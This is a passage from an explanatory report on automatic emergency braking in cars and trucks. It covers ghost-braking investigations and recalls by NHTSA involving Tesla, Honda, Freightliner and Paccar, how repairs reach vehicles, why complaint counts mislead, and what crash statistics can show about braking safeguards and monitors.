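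The drawback is that carmakers know the tests in advance. American law requires safety standards to be objective, and NHTSA says that FMVSS No. 127 specifies all the conditions a manufacturer needs to know. A carmaker can therefore train its detector and monitor to recognise the official mannequins perfectly. A monitor that rejects 8% of images of people in work clothes would still pass if the mannequin wore something else. SMIRK's engineers could see how poorly their monitor performed on images of a construction worker only because they had kept him out of the training data.

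Nobody has to repeat the track tests before a carmaker replaces the detector by remote update, although the updated car must still comply with the regulations.

NHTSA could reduce the first problem without inspecting the model. The standard already lets it choose any gap between 12 and 40 m for the test in which the vehicle ahead brakes, so a carmaker cannot tune its system to one distance. NHTSA could likewise publish a permitted range for the mannequin's clothing, posture and size, and choose a new combination for each test.

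## Recalls, investigations and repairs after sale

Test tracks cannot reproduce every bridge, shadow and badly fitted radar that could affect a car's braking. Manufacturers find many faults only after sale, from warranty claims, complaints and data stored in customers' cars. They can then change the software, recalibrate a sensor, switch a function off or recall the cars. In the United States, action after sale is the main protection against ghost braking, because NHTSA chose to rely on its power to investigate defects.

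### What the car records

The most useful record of a ghost braking incident shows what the sensors reported just before the car braked. According to Honda's *Vehicle Data Recordings*, which covers Canadian models, the car stores images of the road ahead whenever its collision braking operates, along with its speed, the driver's use of the pedals, and the distance and relative speed of the target. An engineer can often tell at once from such an image whether there was anything to brake for. But technicians need special tools to read the data, and the image recording may be switched off.

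As in shadow mode, if the car records data only when it brakes automatically, the recordings will leave out emergencies in which the system failed to brake. The manufacturer must therefore also save data when the driver brakes hard or the car senses an impact.

Two Honda recalls unrelated to AEB show how much time good records can save. Motor1's *Honda Just Recalled a Bunch of Cars Over Stalling Engines* (2025) describes an engine-software fault that Honda noticed in December 2023 in data sent by its cars. Honda recalled 294,612 vehicles 13 months later. A power-steering fault took almost five years to lead to a recall, according to La Opinión's *Honda retira más de 635,000 autos por una falla en la dirección* (2026). Reports began in November 2021, but Honda learned nothing from the first parts it examined because earlier inspections had erased the error codes. The supplier reproduced the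 fault only in August 2025, and Honda decided on a recall in October 2026. A detector's mistake may be even harder to reproduce without an image, since it can depend on the exact light and angle.

### How repairs reach the cars

| Measure | What it can find or repair | Typical speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote update | Software faults, including a weak detector | Days or weeks once the software is ready | A new mistake can reach every car |
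| Staged release | Faults in the update itself | Adds days or weeks | The first cars drive too little to reveal rare failures |
| Update at a dealer | The same faults, in cars without remote updates | Months | Some owners never come |
| Recalibration | A sensor that has moved or points the wrong way | One workshop visit | Somebody must notice the error first |
| Temporary disabling | A fault that nobody can repair yet | As fast as an update | Removes useful braking too |
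| Recall | Any safety defect, through one of the remedies above | Months or years to establish the defect | Requires evidence of a defect |

A recall is a legal procedure in which the manufacturer notifies owners of a safety defect and repairs it for free. If the repair requires a dealer, many cars go unrepaired for months. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V031* (2026) shows that in Honda's engine recall, which went well, dealers had repaired 43% of the cars by the first report, in April 2025, and 92% a year later. Trucks can take longer. In a Paccar recall for a loss of anti-lock braking and stability control, dealers had repaired 70% of 220,764 trucks about 15 months after letters to owners began to go out, which left more than 65,000 unrepaired, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V915* (2026).

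Remote updates avoid this delay and can add a safeguard that the car lacked when it was sold. Tesla sent six updates to cars whose remote parking feature NHTSA was investigating. The last, in November 2025, added object detections from a separate neural network, according to the agency's closing statement in Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026). An update cannot add a missing sensor, however, so a second network has to use data from the car's existing sensors, such as camera images.

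Staged release limits the damage from a bad update. Suppose a manufacturer first sends new software to 5,000 cars that each drive 40 km a day. In two weeks they cover 2.8 million km. At 0.7 ghost brakings per million km, the rate in the earlier veto example, the manufacturer should expect about two, or about six if the update has tripled the rate. A rule that stops the release at the fifth ghost braking would stop a good update 5% of the time and the bad one 70% of the time.

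The manufacturer can learn little about missed emergencies from the same trial. If the update triples their rate from 0.064 per million km, the expected number in two weeks rises from about 0.2 to 0.5, so the manufacturer will probably see none. It needs evidence from simulation and replayed drives before it releases the update, because the first customers' drives cannot provide enough evidence in time.

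Disabling a function is sometimes the quickest repair. The Trucker's *Mack and Volvo recall over 4000 trucks over safety concerns* reports that the two companies are recalling 1,242 tanker trucks whose software miscalculates axle loads, and that dealers will switch off the trailer-braking calculation that uses those loads. Switching off AEB is a greater loss. At the invented rates from the veto example, ten false detections and two real emergencies per million km, disabling AEB prevents ten ghost brakings but removes automatic braking in two emergencies. This does more good than harm only if losing the braking in an emergency is less than five times as harmful as a ghost braking. A manufacturer can often do better by disabling only the part that fails, such as braking for stationary objects above a certain speed.

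### Tesla: shadows on sunny highways

In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Complaints about unexpected braking had risen from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314. The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026).

The Teslas braked needlessly while adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on. NHTSA treats these events as separate from AEB, which works whether or not those functions are on and gives a warning when it intervenes. The case therefore doesn't show how often Tesla's AEB brakes needlessly, but it does show how a regulator handles such braking in a car that relies on cameras.

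Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 mph (4.5 to 8.9 m/s) over one to three seconds at highway speed. Many drivers described sunshine and shadows on the road. They usually ended the braking by pressing the accelerator, which most people in the simulator study by Paula and colleagues failed to do. The Tesla drivers may have had more practice, or more time, since the braking was often gentler.

NHTSA identified no collisions and concluded that the hazard was low. If the car in front slows by 10 to 20 mph, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 s and then brakes equally hard, the gap shrinks by 7 to 13 m. A car following one second behind at 30 m/s has a gap of 30 m, which is enough. A car only 10 m behind might have hit the one in front if the drop in speed was close to 20 mph.

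Some of Tesla's data matched the timing of its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Together with the shadows, this suggests that the learned perception system detected obstacles that radar would not have confirmed. However, NHTSA did not name a cause, and a change in the cruise-control software at the same time could produce a similar pattern.

Tesla released two updates to address phantom braking in February and March 2022. NHTSA counted 45 reported incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before it closed the investigation. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that NHTSA said the updates appeared to have worked. However, the closing report mentions the updates and the decline without stating that the updates caused it.

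### Honda: confusion, dirt or software?

NHTSA began investigating the Honda Insight and Passport in March 2024. In January 2025 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall request. By then, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), the investigation covered an estimated 295,125 vehicles, and 475 of them had been the subject of a report. Three reports alleged a crash. There is no sign that NHTSA has since closed the investigation or that Honda has recalled these vehicles for ghost braking, so the investigation was apparently still open in early December 2026.

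Honda told NHTSA that some customers may not have adequately understood the system and its limits. Many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or called it normal. One dealer blamed dirt on the logo in front of the radar, according to CBT News, but the owner thought the logo was clean and said the problem returned after cleaning.

A larger investigation covers 2.99 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*. NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints about them by April 2024, including 31 alleging a crash and 50 alleging an injury. Honda again suggested that some customers had misunderstood the system.

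The Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord* reported in April 2026 that a jury had decided for Honda in a class action over 2017–2019 CR-Vs and 2018–2020 Accords. Honda had argued that no system can be perfect, that an imperfect one is not necessarily legally defective, and that the manual warns drivers about the system's limits.

Three months later, Honda offered new braking software for the same model years. The first version of Honda's *Product Update* (2026), dated 24 July, told dealers that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration. A week later, Honda replaced this wording with a description of the update as a way to "enhance driver experience" by changing when the car slows and by how much. The new version also mentions cruise control and lane-departure functions.

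The verdict and the update can both be reasonable, since engineers can improve a product that a jury did not find defective. But the first wording makes it hard to believe that customers' expectations were the whole problem. The update is not a recall, and it does not cover the Insight, the Passport and the newer Accords and CR-Vs under investigation.

In its reply to NHTSA about the Accord and CR-V, Honda put its incident data, sensor specifications and calibration procedures in separate files and marked many of them as confidential, so the public cannot tell whether the fault lay in the camera, the radar or the braking rules. Carmakers have legitimate trade secrets, but this confidentiality also prevents outside engineers from learning from the failures.

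### Freightliner and Western Star: 18 complaints become 347 reports

In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into ghost braking by Freightliner trucks based on 18 complaints. There were no known crashes. Some drivers said it happened near bridges and overhead signs, according to Trucking Dive. In some cases, the truck stopped completely in its lane.

By October 2025, NHTSA had reports about 347 different trucks, 24 involving a crash and one a death. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) shows that 21 of the crash reports came from the files of the manufacturer, Daimler Truck North America, and only three from complaints to the government. NHTSA upgraded the investigation, which now covers an estimated 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks from 2017 to 2022.

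Daimler said the vast majority of the false activations were very short and slowed the truck by 5 mph (2.2 m/s). By the same calculation as for Tesla, that shortens the gap to the vehicle behind by about 3.4 m, so a typical event should be harmless. The crashes presumably come from less typical cases, in which the truck brakes longer or harder or the driver behind is following very closely.

NHTSA also compared four braking systems on these trucks. Three versions of Detroit Assurance had similar failure rates, while Wabco's OnGuard had a much lower rate of claims on trucks of the same models and years. This is unusually good evidence because the roads and vehicles were much the same, and it suggests that the failures came from the braking system's design and that better results were possible. However, OnGuard could also have fewer false alarms because it brakes later or less often in real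 emergencies, and NHTSA gives no figures for braking in real emergencies.

In April 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026) asked Daimler for the stored data on each incident, including the truck's speed before and after, how long and how hard it braked, and which system gave the command. It also asked for the required false-positive rate, the thresholds for detecting a misaligned sensor, and how far a driver must press the accelerator to override the brakes. These are the right questions for judging most of the measures around a detector. Daimler's answers were due on 8 June, and the investigation was still active in November, according to Land Line.

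Lockridge (2025), in *Daimler Trucks Recalled for AEB Brake Light Error*, reports that nearly 1,900 newer Daimler trucks were recalled because a software error could keep the brake lights off during automatic braking. This fault would make ghost braking more dangerous, because a driver behind would have to notice the shrinking gap without brake lights.

### Paccar: a wrong mounting position

Of the four cases, Paccar's November 2026 recall of more than 6,000 Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks has the clearest cause. According to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, the radar software fails to save its settings and returns to a default. It then assumes the radar is mounted farther left than it is, so the truck may brake for stationary or slow objects in the left lane.

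Even this explanation is incomplete. If the software only placed everything too far to the left, an object in the left lane should seem farther from the truck's path. The wrong setting probably also affects another part of the calculation.

By 4 November, Paccar had received eight reports and eight warranty claims, and knew of no injuries. It estimates that 0.1% of the recalled trucks, about six, have the fault. Dealers will update the software. All the trucks are 2027 models, so the company found the problem early.

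A similar mistake can cause the opposite failure. FleetOwner's *Recall Roundup* reports that Altec, which builds utility trucks, moved the radar on 55 vehicles without recalibrating the braking system, so the trucks may brake too late. Some are 2019 models. The error could have gone unnoticed for so long because a driver might never experience the delay before an emergency.

### Which safeguard could have helped

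| Case | Most likely cause | What is not public | Best runtime safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Learned camera perception misreading shadows | NHTSA's view of the cause, and what the updates changed | A second sensor that must confirm the obstacle |
| Honda Insight and Passport | Unknown; Honda blames driver expectation, one dealer a dirty radar | The stored images and sensor data | Depends on the cause |
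| Honda Accord and CR-V | Software, according to Honda's first bulletin | Which part of the software | Gentler braking until the evidence is strong |
| Freightliner and Western Star | Possibly radar echoes from bridges and signs | Whether learned perception contributed | Camera confirmation of stationary objects |
| Paccar | Configuration: a wrong mounting position | Why the wrong position selects the left lane | A check of the stored settings at start-up |

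Monitors that look for unfamiliar images would probably have helped little in the Tesla case. A sunny highway with shadows is among the most common scenes in any driving data, and is well within the conditions engineers design cruise control for. Waiting for a few more images before braking would also have helped little, because braking that lasted one to three seconds suggests that many of the false detections persisted. Radar does not respond to shadows, but these cars no longer used it.

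In the Freightliner trucks, the sensors' roles may be reversed. Many radars measure height poorly, so a bridge can look like a stationary vehicle, while a camera can show that the road continues beneath it. Truck drivers have told NHTSA that overpass shadows trigger their brakes. A driver cannot tell whether the system reacted to the shadow or to the bridge, but the stored sensor data could show which it was.

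Limits on braking would have reduced the harm in all of these cases but would not have prevented the mistakes. A simple rule that compares the stored mounting position with the factory value would catch Paccar's fault before the truck moves, with no need for a braking limit or a learned monitor. A comparison with the camera might also work, if the camera places the object in the next lane.

### Why complaint counts mislead

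The four investigations differ enormously in how many incidents reached the regulator.

| Vehicles | Complaints to NHTSA | Reports known to the manufacturer | Manufacturer's reports per 1,000 vehicles | Reports of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | 1,182 | 25,731 | 37 | 0 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 106 | 412 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Honda Accord and CR-V | 1,294 | 1,991 | 0.7 | 31 |
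| Freightliner and Western Star | 32 | 345 | 1.4 | 24 |

Tesla knew of about 22 reports for every complaint that NHTSA received, while Honda knew of fewer than two per complaint in the Accord and CR-V case. Tesla's rate per vehicle is 26 times Honda's for the Insight and Passport, yet Tesla's row is the only one without a crash. Tesla owners may find it easier or more worthwhile to report a mild event. The counts also cover different periods and kinds of braking, so they can't be used to rank the vehicles by safety.

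Publicity also affects the number of complaints. NHTSA noted that complaints about Tesla rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage. Of the 1,182 complaints, 868 came after the agency opened the case. The later decline is also hard to interpret, because some owners will have sold their cars, stopped using cruise control or become used to the braking. NHTSA did not publish a count per million kilometres driven with the function switched on, which would show whether the software improved.

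Fleet records make such comparisons easier. NHTSA analysed 7,632 reports of hard braking by robotaxis run by Cruise and found ten crashes, according to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*. That is about one crash in 760 events, whereas one in 14 of the Freightliner reports describes a crash. People are more likely to report braking that ends in a crash, so complaints undercount braking events and make each one seem more dangerous than it is. Cruise recalled its 1,194 cars, and NHTSA closed the case after data showed less hard braking following the updates.

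Investigators also depend on the manufacturer cooperating and staying in business. Fisker went bankrupt soon after NHTSA asked it about ghost braking in its Ocean model. According to The Brake Report's *Fisker Ocean AEB Investigation Closes*, the agency interviewed owners and searched online forums but found no consistent pattern, and it closed the case without reaching a conclusion.

Owners rarely complain that automatic braking missed an emergency, and even a driver who crashes may blame the weather or their own inattention. NHTSA investigated crashes of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, covering 2.4 million cars, because companies must report certain crashes involving automation. It listed no owner complaints.

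This imbalance gives manufacturers an incentive to respond to complaints by raising the detection threshold. Doing so reduces ghost braking and complaints, while any additional missed emergencies stay hidden. Honda's update changes when and how strongly its cars slow down, but the company has not published how the new software performs in real emergencies. A regulator that accepts an update as a remedy for ghost braking should ask for test results on both ghost braking and missed emergencies.

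### What crash statistics can and cannot isolate

The overall effect of AEB is much better documented than the effect of any one safeguard. The insurance institute's figures, a 50% reduction in rear-end crashes and 27% in pedestrian crashes, measure the combined effect of warnings, sensors, brakes and software. NHTSA's administrator said in November 2026 that AEB "prevents countless crashes", but that is not a current estimate. Ghost braking would have to cause a great many crashes to cancel out the benefit.

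Studies of AEB's effect on crashes compare cars that have it with cars that do not. Nearly all cars with AEB also have limits, checks and some kind of fallback, and no one sells the same cars without these measures, so the studies cannot isolate the measures' effect. A study that counts only crashes in which the equipped car hits the vehicle ahead also misses crashes in which ghost braking causes another vehicle to hit the equipped car from behind.

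The effect of a monitor may be too small to detect. In the veto example, the monitor blocks 3% of justified braking. If AEB would otherwise halve rear-end crashes, the monitor lowers that reduction from 50% to about 48.5%. Differences in drivers, tyres and weather could easily produce a larger change. However, the blocked 3% could include most of the cases in which the car should brake for people wearing one kind of clothing.

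Li Auto's comparison of its learned braking trigger with its rule-based system comes closer to isolating the effect of one component. The result supports using machine learning to decide when to brake, but it doesn't separate the trigger's effect from that of the filters and checks Li Auto built around it.

A manufacturer could isolate the effect of a new monitor with a staged release. It could send the monitor to a random half of the cars, leave everything else unchanged, and compare ghost braking, crashes and sudden braking by drivers in the two groups. The monitor could first run in shadow mode, recording which detections it would have blocked without blocking them. Engineers could then check those recordings for real pedestrians before letting the monitor affect braking in customers' cars.
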